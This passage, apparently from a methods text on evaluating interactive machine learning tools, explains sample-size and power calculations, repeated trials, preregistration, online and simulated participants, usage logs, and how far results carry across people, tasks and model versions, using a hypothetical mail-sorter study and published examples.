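The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.4, the formula gives 98, and an exact calculation gives 100. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of participants needed.

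If each person uses both tools, the total number of people is approximately

2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where r is the correlation between a person's two scores. When r is 0.5, the total is about 50 for d = 0.4. The number falls as r rises, because each person's result with one tool says more about what to expect from them with the other.

| Difference (d) | Two groups, people in each | Each person uses both tools, total people (r = 0.5) |
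|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 394 | 199 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 15 |

The most common sample size at CHI is twelve. If all twelve people use both tools, a study has only about a 24% chance of detecting a standardized difference (d) of 0.4. The chance reaches 80% only when d is about 0.9, or about 1.8 with two groups of six who each use one tool.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With twelve people using both tools, the observed difference must be at least about 0.64 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.4, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by more than half. A team that plans its study around the published figure will then recruit too few people.

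Few researchers seem to do this calculation. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, cite a review of 519 experimental CHI papers in which only five used power analysis. They also report that in their earlier work on how software developers handle security, 11 of the 20 quantitative studies that gave enough information to check had too little power to detect even a large effect.

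The hardest part of the calculation is choosing d. Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but critics object that what counts as small or large depends on the subject. A small improvement in finding a dangerous error could matter more than a large improvement in how fast people find a menu. Caine mentions a general default of d = 0.5 with 85% power, which requires about 73 people in each group. It is usually better to start from the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as a four-point gain in F1, and convert it to d.

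Taking d from a small pilot is risky. If a pilot with six people in each group finds d = 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 1.5. A pilot is more useful for revealing unclear instructions, tasks that everyone completes, and dropout. *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”* (2026) points out that other fields have formal definitions and reporting checklists for pilot studies, while human-computer interaction has hardly any. Researchers should therefore report what their pilot was for and what they changed as a result.

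### More trials are not more people

Having each participant do more trials is often cheaper than recruiting more participants, and it helps up to a point. A single judgement about whether a message is in the right folder is a poor measure of someone's ability, because the message may be unusually easy or the person may guess. Averaging several judgements reduces this noise.

Suppose two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, and a comparison needs 100 people in each group if everyone makes one judgement. It needs 40 people per group if everyone makes four judgements, and 25 if everyone makes sixteen. More judgements can never bring the number below 20, because they don't reduce the differences between people.

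The correlation also means that a researcher can't treat every judgement as a separate participant. Someone who misunderstands the sorter will probably get many messages wrong for the same reason. If n people each make k judgements, and two judgements by the same person have correlation c, the data are worth about

n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent judgements. Twelve people judging 20 messages each make 240 judgements. If c is 0.2, these are worth 240/4.8, or 50. A comparison of two groups that ignores the correlation would produce an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Sixty people judging four messages each also make 240 judgements, but theirs are worth 150.

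The same mistake is easy to make with trained models. If 20 people each train a sorter and the researcher tests every sorter on 400 messages, the 8,000 predictions measure each sorter quite accurately, but they come from only 20 people. A simple solution is to compare one score per person. Researchers can also use a multilevel model, which estimates the differences between people and between trials separately.

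Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, had 100 people talk to several versions of a chatbot, some with training or instructions meant to help them infer what a user was thinking. Each person ranked the versions' replies in three rounds. About half the people compared versions of GPT-4o, and the other half compared versions of Llama 3.1. The published statistics match a test that correctly treated each half as about 50 people rather than about 150 rankings.

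### Several outcomes, exclusions and a plan made in advance

A study that measures comprehension, trust, validation and correction has four chances to find a difference by luck. If the tools are equally good, the outcomes are independent and each test uses a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. If the outcomes are related, the chance is lower but still above 5%.

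One solution is to divide the 5% level by four and test each outcome at 1.25%. For d = 0.4, this raises the number of people in each group from 100 to about 140. Alternatively, the researcher can choose one main outcome in advance and present the others as secondary. The second approach needs fewer people, but the researcher has to accept a disappointing result on the main outcome even if a secondary one looks exciting.

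Testing whether an effect depends on another factor requires even more people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether explanations help novices more than experts. If the difference between the two groups' benefits is as large as the overall benefit, detecting it takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall benefit.

Exclusions reduce the sample and can also bias it. A researcher who needs 100 participants in each group and expects to lose 15% should recruit 118 per group. Leaving out a person whose software crashed is reasonable, but excluding people because their model ended up poor is much harder to defend. Unequal losses are another warning sign. If 20% of people give up on the difficult tool and 2% give up on the easy one, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, even though people were assigned to them at random.

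Researchers can guard against convenient choices by preregistering the study, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should include the number of participants, the main outcome, the rules for exclusions, the analysis and when recruitment will stop. A researcher who tests the data after every 20 people, up to 100, and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Researchers who want to look early can use stricter significance thresholds designed for repeated tests.

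Preregistration lets readers see which results the researchers predicted and which they found afterwards. Researchers can still run unplanned analyses, which are often how they notice something interesting. But preregistration doesn't make up for having too few participants or a poor measure.

### When a study finds no difference

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but in a small study they are usually compatible with large differences too. With twelve people in each group and identical averages, the 95% confidence interval for Cohen's d runs from about −0.85 to 0.85, so either tool could be better by an amount that is large by Cohen's standards.

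To show that two tools are practically equivalent, the researcher must first decide the largest difference that would not matter. The usual test then requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to fall within that limit. If the limit is 0.4 standard deviations and the tools are truly equal, 80% power requires about 108 people in each group, roughly as many as are needed to detect a difference of that size.

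Gong and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbot versions (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and p = 0.94 for Llama), and they conclude that the differences were too subtle for people to notice consistently. That may explain why participants agreed so little, but they could also have had clear but conflicting preferences, as the researchers acknowledge. The GPT-4o version instructed to anticipate the user's needs came first in 29.1% of rankings, compared with 21.9% for the ordinary version. A rough 95% interval for this seven-point difference runs from −4 to 19 points, and it is probably too narrow because it treats the rankings as independent, so the study can't rule out that many people would prefer the new version.

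### What small qualitative studies contribute

One person is enough to show that something can happen. One of the eight practitioners corrected a prediction without finding the fault behind it, which showed that people can succeed with the tool for the wrong reason. Seven more people doing the same would have given some indication of how common this is.

Sperrle and colleagues describe a study of ATMSeer, a tool for steering the automated search for a good model. Nine of its 13 participants said they would consider a familiar model over an unfamiliar one that performed better. A designer can learn from this that some users care about more than accuracy, and can ask them why. The percentage, 69%, is much less useful because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 91%, so reporting "nine of 13" gives readers a better sense of the evidence.

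Ma and colleagues point out that qualitative research aims for a deep understanding of behaviour and may not prioritise generality. A power calculation is the wrong way to plan such a study. Many qualitative researchers instead keep recruiting until new participants stop adding relevant information, a point they call saturation. As Caine notes, nobody can know in advance when saturation will happen, and it is hard to prove afterwards. Researchers can make a claim of saturation easier to check by reporting which new themes each successive participant added.

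A small group can also provide a lot of information over time. In one project that Sperrle and colleagues describe, a team met five experts every two weeks for four months while developing a tool to predict diabetes. That is long enough for experts to change their minds and notice problems that a one-hour session would miss. However, experts who help design a tool may judge it more kindly than strangers would. Another team ran its tool inside a company for four months and then interviewed the three most active users. These users could explain how the tool was useful, but people who had given up on it could have explained its faults better.

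Researchers can sometimes supplement a study of a few experts with a more objective measure. El-Assady and colleagues had experts refine models that sort texts by topic. Independent raters then judged the original and refined models without knowing which was which. Adding raters makes the judgement of each model more reliable, but it doesn't show how other experts would have refined the original models.

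Some populations, such as astronauts, are too small to provide 200 participants. Caine recommends reporting the number of participants calculated by a power analysis, the number actually tested, and the reason for the difference. Researchers can still compare tools with a small sample, but they should report the confidence interval and avoid claiming more precision than the sample allows.

### The number for the mail sorter

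The planned mail-sorter study uses sets of three people: one with word weights, one who can only label, and one who watches. If the smallest gain worth having is four points of F1 and the standard deviation is ten points, the effect size d is 0.4 and the study needs 100 complete sets, or 300 people for an hour each. Losing one person spoils a set, so a researcher who expects to lose one set in ten should recruit 112 sets, or 336 people.

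Fewer participants would be needed if each person used both versions, but they would carry knowledge from the first to the second. Dropping the watchers would cut the number of sessions by a third, but the study could then no longer test whether people learn anything from having control. If only an eight-point gain would justify adding the controls, d is 0.8 and 26 complete sets of three are enough, or 78 people before allowing for losses. For comparison, the original EluciDebug study had 77 people in two groups, which gave it 80% power to detect a d of about 0.65.

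The standard deviation is a guess until the researcher has some data. A pilot with twelve people only narrows the true value to between about 0.7 and 1.7 times the measured one. The number of people needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the study might need half as many as planned or nearly three times as many. A cautious researcher would plan for a larger standard deviation than the pilot's, or preregister a rule for recalculating the sample size partway through from the overall spread of scores, without comparing the groups.

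## Larger samples through online workers, simulated users and usage logs

The mail-sorter study needs at least 300 people, more than most teams can bring into a laboratory. A team can instead recruit people online, simulate users with programs, or study the logs of a tool people already use. These methods produce a lot of data cheaply, but they need checks that a laboratory session doesn't.

### Online workers

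Platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) connect researchers with people who do short tasks for pay. The researcher sets entry requirements, such as country, language and a record of accepted work, and posts a link to the study. These platforms suit tasks that need no expertise, such as sorting posts about hockey and baseball. They are riskier for testing a diabetes model meant for nurses, because the researcher may have only a worker's word that they are a nurse.

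Pay should cover the time the task takes, including instructions and waiting. A bonus for accuracy can encourage effort, but it also rewards people for getting help from a chatbot.

Researchers usually add attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading them would get right, but what people do in the task is often more revealing. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had people edit summaries for a particular audience, while a language model used the edits to adapt later summaries. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, leaving 30. The second rule assumes that the first summary always needed editing, though looser rules did not significantly change the conclusions. Exclusions were also most common in one version of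 the system, possibly because it took longer to load, so the remaining groups may have differed in patience.

### Participants who use language models

Language models can pass most attention checks, so passing one no longer shows that a person wrote the answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured the problem with a survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who admitted using AI.

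| Platform and version | Participants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk, 5 minutes | 49 | 84% |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. The differences within Prolific are much less certain, because 8% is only four people, and a fall from four to none could be luck (p = 0.12). Asking people not to use AI is easy, so it is still worth doing.

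These figures are estimates, because nobody knows exactly who used a language model. Participants may paste in answers they wrote themselves in another program, or retype a chatbot's answer. Self-reports don't resolve this, since nobody on Prolific admitted using AI. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) also reports that classifiers, behavioural signs and self-reports gave different estimates.

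Excluding people who finish very quickly, an older quality check, would not have helped, because flagged participants took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. A comprehension question, another older check, worked better: 67% of flagged participants answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others. However, all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried also got it right. The researchers suspect that some people used a chatbot for the open questions and clicked through the rest carelessly.

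In an MTurk study that blocked copying and pasting, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a language model, and 29% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question. It is probably better to allow pasting, log it with participants' consent, and report the results with and without the flagged participants.

In the mail-sorter study, the written explanations are the easiest part for participants to do with a chatbot. Training the sorter takes many actions in an unfamiliar interface, but an agent that operates a web browser might manage those too. Xu and Malkin found no such agents among their participants, though they collected their data before these agents were widely available. In their own tests, agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people, but a study run now shouldn't rely on such refusals.

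### Scripted labellers

A simulated user takes a participant's place, and the kinds in use assume very different things about people.

| Simulated user | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|
| Script that always gives the right label | They know every answer and never slip |
| Script with an error rate | They make mistakes in the pattern the researcher chose |
| Program trained on the study's questions | They can use all the relevant information on the screen |
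| Language model playing a participant | They respond roughly as its training data would lead one to expect |

A script that is always right, like the one Teso and Kersting used to correct explanations, tests how well the learning method works with ideal feedback. If the mail sorter still sorts badly after 200 correct labels, the team should fix the learning method before recruiting participants.

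A script with an error rate is more realistic, but the pattern of errors matters as much as the rate. Suppose a script mislabels 10% of messages at random. If three such scripts label each message, the majority label is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the 10% are sarcastic messages that everyone misreads, the majority label is wrong 10% of the time. A pilot can show which messages people mislabel and whether they make more mistakes towards the end of a session. The researcher can build both patterns into the script, but it can't reproduce misunderstandings of the task that the researcher did not anticipate.

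### Simulating a particular use of an explanation

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, developed a method, SimEvals, for deciding which explanations are worth testing with people:

1. The researcher defines the question participants will have to answer, such as "Did this model's training data contain an error?", and generates many examples with known answers.
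2. For each kind of explanation, a program learns to answer the question from exactly the information a participant would see.
3. The researcher tests each program on new examples and compares their accuracy.

The table compares the programs with MTurk workers on two questions. The first was whether raising one of a person's recorded values, such as age, would raise the model's output. The second was whether someone had filled gaps in the training data with an average value. About 20 people saw each kind of information. SHAP, like LIME, scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A GAM is a model that people can read as separate curves, one per feature.

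| Question | Information shown | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a value | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

For both questions, the explanations that helped the program most also helped people most. But people were right only about two thirds of the time where the program was almost perfect. The program's score shows whether the answer can be worked out from the display, which people may still fail to do. A low score is therefore a fairly good reason to drop a display, though it can mislead if people know something about the subject that the program was never taught. A display with a high score still needs to be tested with people.

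SimEvals can also settle details of a study's design, such as how many cases to show at once. With SHAP scores for a single case, the program detected the data error 63% of the time, compared with 84% for ten cases and 99.8% for a hundred. Chen and colleagues therefore showed people charts of 1,000 cases. A study that showed one case at a time would probably have failed whichever type of explanation it tested.

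All the clear agreements in the table involve large gaps, and Chen and colleagues warn that small ones may not carry over to people. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) later compared SimEvals with an existing study of fraud detection. Both found no difference between three explanation methods, but the comparison had limited statistical power, which weakens this support for SimEvals.

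### Language models as participants

A language model can read instructions, answer questions and write comments, so it can stand in for a participant in almost any on-screen study. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five published studies of explanations and ran them with 14 language models to check whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

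One of the five studies was about correcting a model. In the original, by Bhattacharya and colleagues, 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data with one of three dashboards. One described the data, one explained the model, and the one that did both worked best. Six of the 14 language models reproduced the full order of the dashboards, six swapped two neighbours, and two got the order mostly backwards. Kenny and colleagues point out that 12 of the 14 correlations were positive. However, guessing would give a positive correlation half the time, because three of the six possible orders do. A swap can also matter a great deal, since the team would build the wrong dashboard if the top two were swapped.

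Kenny and colleagues explain why a language model can rank two designs correctly even when its scores are wrong. Suppose people score 80% with design A and 74% with design B, while the model scores 90% and 87%. Its errors of 10 and 13 points differ by only 3 points, less than the 6-point gap between people's scores, so it still ranks A first. If its error for B were 17 points, it would score 91% with B and reverse the order. The order is correct whenever the errors differ by less than people's scores do. This is more likely when the gap between people's scores is large, but researchers usually need a study because they don't know how large the gap is.

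Language models also produce effects that people do not show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a comparison with 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant result from it would be almost no help in predicting whether people would show the effect. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect real effects, so not all of the 83% are necessarily false alarms. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) is more positive about models' ability to detect effects and their direction, but it covers only one task, about news headlines, and found models unreliable on the size of effects and how they varied between groups.

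Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether language models could replace people in a study of reliance on AI. In the original study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 90% of the time. One small language model standing in for them never relied on the AI, and another did so at least two thirds of the time even when the AI sounded unsure. The best model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subject areas, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have been off by 4.6. Wang and Hu tested older open models and had to reconstruct part of the original materials, so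 newer models might do better, but a team would have to show that before relying on them.

### Differences between people, fatigue and misunderstanding

Running one language model 100 times is more like questioning one person 100 times than questioning 100 people. The answers vary, but Kenny and colleagues point out that this variation doesn't reproduce the differences between people in expertise or attention. They found that about 100 runs gave a fairly stable ranking, but this means only that the same model would probably produce the same ranking again.

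Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users ask the same AI agent for help with 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. The simulated users also gave the agent more details at the start and complained less. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it more like a person, it behaved more like people in some ways, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

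The people in that study were also playing the role of customers, so they may have been more patient than someone whose flight had really been cancelled. If so, the true gap could be wider.

Simulated users may also represent some people worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent succeeded on 18 shopping tasks 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Part of these gaps may come from how the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty. They called a task hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five about a third of the time. The sorting can't explain why the gap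 was larger for one group, because both groups had the same tasks. Changing only the model that played the user also moved the agent's success rate on the full set of tasks from 67% to 76%.

Fatigue may have affected the results of Gröner and Chiou's editing study. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods of learning from edits beat a non-learning system after one round, then stopped improving. With people, only one method seemed to improve over ten rounds. But everyone who used it apparently began deleting sentences without rewriting much, so their edits may have shrunk because they were tired rather than because the method improved. That group had only eight people, so the evidence is weak, but a study using only simulated users, which don't tire, could not have revealed this possibility.

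Their simulated users also edited differently from people. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words) after GPT-4o edited them and 88 after people did.

Misunderstanding is harder to simulate because researchers don't know in advance what people will get wrong. Kenny and colleagues found that some language models had trouble interpreting the information in the dashboard task, but people may misread different things. A more modest use of simulated users is to find ambiguous wording. In the method from *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers read the reasoning of simulated respondents from different groups to check whether they interpreted a question in the same way. If the interpretations differ, the researchers can rewrite the question before any person sees it, but people may still be confused by a question that the simulated respondents all interpreted in the same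 way.

### Steerability probes without participants

An automated steerability probe measures how a model responds to a fixed set of requests. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite texts towards 2,048 goals. Formulas measured each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length on scales from 0 to 1. A program turned each goal into a prompt, such as a request to make the text slightly more formal. Unusual combinations of changes, such as making a text more formal but shorter, counted as much as common ones.

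Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the goal is to raise the difficulty to 0.6 and leave the formality alone. The model's rewrite has a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.6. It fell short by 0.1 of the requested 0.3, so its miscalibration is 0.33. The side-effect score is the unrequested change divided by the total distance the text moved:

0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.71.

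This is close to the median of 0.718 for Llama 3.3 70B, the best model on this measure. Among the models tested, larger and newer ones were better at changing a text by the right amount but hardly better at avoiding side effects. Both scores are needed because a model can avoid all side effects by returning the text unchanged, as a smaller model did for 13% of requests in one test.

When that smaller model made four rewrites and the researchers kept the one closest to the goal, its median distance from the goal was 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single rewrite by the much stronger GPT-4.1.

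The probe shows that these models often change things the prompt did not ask them to change, but it does not measure what a person could achieve with them. The probe allows only one request, whereas a person might notice that the text has become stiff and ask for plainer words. But a person might also describe the goal less clearly than the program did, or fail to recognise the best of several rewrites without formulas to measure them. Vafa and colleagues needed hundreds of online participants because they wanted to know what people could achieve.

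### Usage logs

Once people use a tool in their own work, its logs can cover thousands of sessions without researchers having to recruit participants. The logs record actions, but most actions have several possible explanations.

| Event in the log | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Which part of the output the user changed | Whether it was wrong or just not to their taste |
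| Override | The user disagreed with a prediction | Whether the user was right |
| Abandoned session | The user stopped before finishing | Whether they gave up, were interrupted or had what they needed |
| Acceptance | The user let the output stand | Whether they looked at it |

Small edits are a weak sign of satisfaction. In Gröner and Chiou's study, people rated each summary's appropriateness before editing it, and the correlation between the rating and the amount of editing was only −0.32. Someone who changes little may be content, tired or in a hurry.

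Acceptance is the least informative logged event, because accepting an output without reading it leaves the same record as accepting it after a careful check. To find out what users missed, researchers have to examine a random sample of accepted outputs. Suppose a mail sorter makes 10,000 predictions and users override 300, of which 240 were wrong. The acceptance rate is 97%. Independent judges then read a random 400 of the 9,700 accepted messages and find 40 in the wrong folder. At that 10% error rate, the accepted messages contain about 970 errors, so users caught 240 of roughly 1,210 errors, or 20%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 16% and 25%.

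Abandoned sessions can also distort averages. Suppose 60 users accept 90% of predictions, another 40 who are less satisfied accept 50%, and everyone receives the same number of predictions. The overall acceptance rate is 74%. If 30 of the less satisfied users leave, it rises to 84%, although the remaining users behave as before and the sorter is no better. The researcher should follow the same users over time and ask some of those who left why they did. To compare two designs, the team can assign users to them at random instead of letting them choose.

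### Combining the methods

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many systems with simulated users and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For an interactive model, a team could work in this order:

1. **Write down the designs and the rule for dropping one.** For the mail sorter, the rule might be that a design goes if it can't reach 80% accuracy on unseen messages with 200 correct labels.
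2. **Simulate.** The team runs the always-right script first, then scripts with several patterns of error. It trains a program on each explanation display and drops displays that don't contain the answer. If it also uses language models as participants, it tries several and ignores small differences between designs.
3. **Pilot with six to eight of the intended users.** The team watches for misunderstandings and fatigue, measures where people make errors, and puts those errors into the scripts. If a design now fails in simulation, it goes too.
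4. **Test the remaining comparison on the intended users.** A power calculation sets the number of people, and simulated participants don't count towards it. Online workers are suitable if the tool is for the general public. If it is for nurses, the participants should be nurses.
5. **Audit the logs after release.** Every month, independent judges check a random sample of accepted outputs, and the team compares the share of errors users catch with the share they caught in the study.

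## How far a result carries to other people, tasks and models

Recruiting online can make a study much larger, but a larger sample doesn't help if the participants aren't the tool's intended users. Suppose 1,000 students try a tool meant for nurses, and 80% manage to correct its model. The 95% confidence interval is about 77% to 82%. If only 55% of nurses could do the same, that interval is more than 20 points too high for nurses, and adding another 9,000 students would only make it narrower. A study of 40 nurses in which 22 succeed gives a much wider interval, from 38% to 71%, but it estimates the success rate among nurses.

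A result has external validity if it also holds for other people, tasks, systems and settings. In interactive machine learning, a result may not carry over when the participants, tasks, interface, model version or length of use differ from those in the study.

The difference between two designs sometimes generalizes better than the success rate of either one. If word controls raise students' success rate from 70% to 80% and nurses' from 50% to 60%, both groups gain 10 percentage points. Researchers have to check whether the gain is similar across groups, however, because a tool may help novices a great deal and experts not at all.

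### People

Participants are often students or online workers because these groups are easy to recruit. Ma and colleagues found 13 papers with user evaluations in language-technology venues, and only three had recruited experts in the relevant field. The others used students or online workers, or did not describe participants' backgrounds.

When students stand in for doctors in a study, it is hard to predict which way the result will be distorted. A student may accept an explanation that a doctor would recognise as medically absurd, so the study would underestimate how many errors doctors catch. But a doctor may ignore a useful explanation out of habit, while a student reads it carefully.

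The best way to find out whether a result holds for the intended users is to recruit them, even if only a few are available. Twelve professional journalists, for example, tested AngleKindling, a tool that suggests angles for news stories. Researchers can also run the main comparison on a larger group that is easier to recruit, such as students, and have a few experts do the same tasks. With 100 students and 15 experts using each version of the tool, the estimated difference in how much the two groups benefit would be uncertain by about 0.8 standard deviations either way. A study of that size could reveal a very large difference, but it couldn't show that experts benefit as much as students.

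"Expert" can also mean either someone who knows the subject or someone experienced with AI. A radiologist, for example, knows the subject but may never have used a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that randomly give some people access to AI, recommends measuring both kinds of expertise before assigning anyone to a group.

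### Tasks as a sample

Researchers often choose faults that participants can see, like the written text that fooled the image model in the slider interviews. Success with these faults is weak evidence that people can handle subtle ones, such as the blurred background in Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

Most researchers treat their participants as a sample of a larger population, but treat their tasks as if no others existed. A tool's benefit varies between tasks as well as between people. Suppose everyone does every task with both versions of a tool. The uncertainty of the average benefit, its standard error, is then

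√(P²/n + T²/m + E²/(n × m)),

where n is the number of people and m the number of tasks. P is the standard deviation of the benefit between people, T is its standard deviation between tasks, and E is the remaining noise in one person's result on one task. The table uses invented values of 10, 6 and 20 percentage points for P, T and E.

| People | Tasks | Standard error of the average benefit |
|---|---|---|
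| 100 | 4 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 16 | 1.9 points |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces the uncertainty, because the result still depends on the same four tasks. Using four times as many tasks nearly halves the uncertainty. Sessions can stay the same length if each of the 100 people does four of the 16 tasks, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points.

The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter. A researcher could list the errors users reported over the past year and draw 16 at random, instead of inventing 16 that show the tool at its best. The paper should also report the result for each task, because an average can hide a task on which the tool does serious harm.

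### Systems that bundle features

Because EluciDebug added explanations and word controls together, a team that copies only the explanations can't know whether it will get the same benefit. *Principles and Guidelines* warns against the similar mistake of giving the AI group a better interface as well as the AI features. It recommends giving the comparison group the same layout with the AI features switched off.

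Researchers can separate the effects of two features, such as explanations and word controls, by building four versions of a system: one with neither feature, one with only explanations, one with only word controls, and one with both. If 200 people are split evenly between the versions, 100 have explanations and 100 don't, while 100 have word controls and 100 don't. Researchers can therefore measure both effects with the same 200 people. Finding out whether the features work better together takes far more people.

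Even a study that isolates one feature tests only one way of building it. If word bars help people correct a mail sorter, the benefit may come from that particular layout. Testing a second design based on the same idea, such as a list of words that the user can reorder, would show whether the idea works. A buyer choosing a finished product only needs to know whether the product as a whole helps.

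### Model versions

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a range of tests of language models, for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI (2026), which compiles the index, found that no later model has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, using Epoch's figures through June 2026, that the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

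A study with 300 participants might take six months to pilot, run and write up. In that time, the leading model would change three or four times. For example, a team that chose GPT-5.1 on its release in November 2025 would have seen OpenAI release GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April, according to Epoch's table.

A new top-ranked model doesn't make every study out of date, because what matters is when the tool's own model changes. The new model may be only slightly better, and many tools keep using an older one. The mail sorter only counts words, so new language models don't affect it.

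Researchers should report the exact model version, its settings and the dates of data collection. "GPT-5.2" is not precise enough, because Epoch's table lists it separately at four levels of reasoning effort. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends pinning the version (preventing updates during the study), but pinning doesn't show how people would do with the next model.

Some findings are more likely than others to hold for a new model. For example, people can't notice a misfiled message they never open, however good the sorter is. Findings that depend on how often or in what ways the model fails are likely to change. These include the share of errors people catch, how much they rely on the model and how many attempts a correction takes. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' study, giving feedback had a clearer effect on trust in the weak model than in the better one. In Vafa and colleagues'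 study, the benefit of repeated attempts differed widely between the ten image models.

Researchers can test whether a result will hold for a better model before that model exists by varying the accuracy of the current one. They could give some participants a sorter that starts at 70% accuracy and others one that starts at 80% or 90%. If word controls add eight points to the weakest sorter and one point to the best, the controls will probably matter less as sorters improve.

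When a new model comes out, researchers should randomly assign new participants to the old model or the new one. If they test only the new model and get a different result, they can't tell whether the model or the participants caused the change. Comparing the two requires the old model to still be available, which is a good reason to include at least one model that researchers can download and keep.

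### The first hour and the following months

Only two of the 39 systems that Ma and colleagues reviewed were tried in everyday use, one for three days and the other for more than six months. Most studies therefore describe beginners. A user may read every explanation in the first hour and none by the third week, or may gradually learn which errors to expect.

In interactive machine learning, the model also changes over those weeks. A mail sorter trained on a hundred labels makes different mistakes from one trained on five thousand, so an experienced user is also working with a different sorter than a new user is.

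A full-length study of 300 people is rarely affordable, but a team could follow 30 people for eight weeks and test them in weeks one, four and eight, each time on new messages. Half would use each version of the tool, so that a change in the kind of mail people receive isn't mistaken for an effect of the tool. The team should also contact those who give up. In a final session, participants could sort messages by hand, which would show whether they have come to depend on the tool.

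### When people refuse to work without the tool

The longer people use a tool, the harder it can be to find anyone willing to work without it. METR, a non-profit research organisation, had this problem in its trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

The first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to speed them up, as Fortune reported.

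METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

Better models may not explain the whole change from a slowdown to a speed-up within a year. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI now, but it considers the new data very weak evidence of how much more. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing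 to accept the restriction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable.

The missing tasks could make a trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 50% of the time on three tenths of them and 5% on the rest. The average saving is 18.5%, but if developers hold back every task in the first group, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

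METR thinks its estimates are probably too low because people are reluctant to give up AI. But that reluctance doesn't prove that AI makes them faster, since they may just find the work more pleasant with it. The developers in the first trial had been wrong about their own speed.

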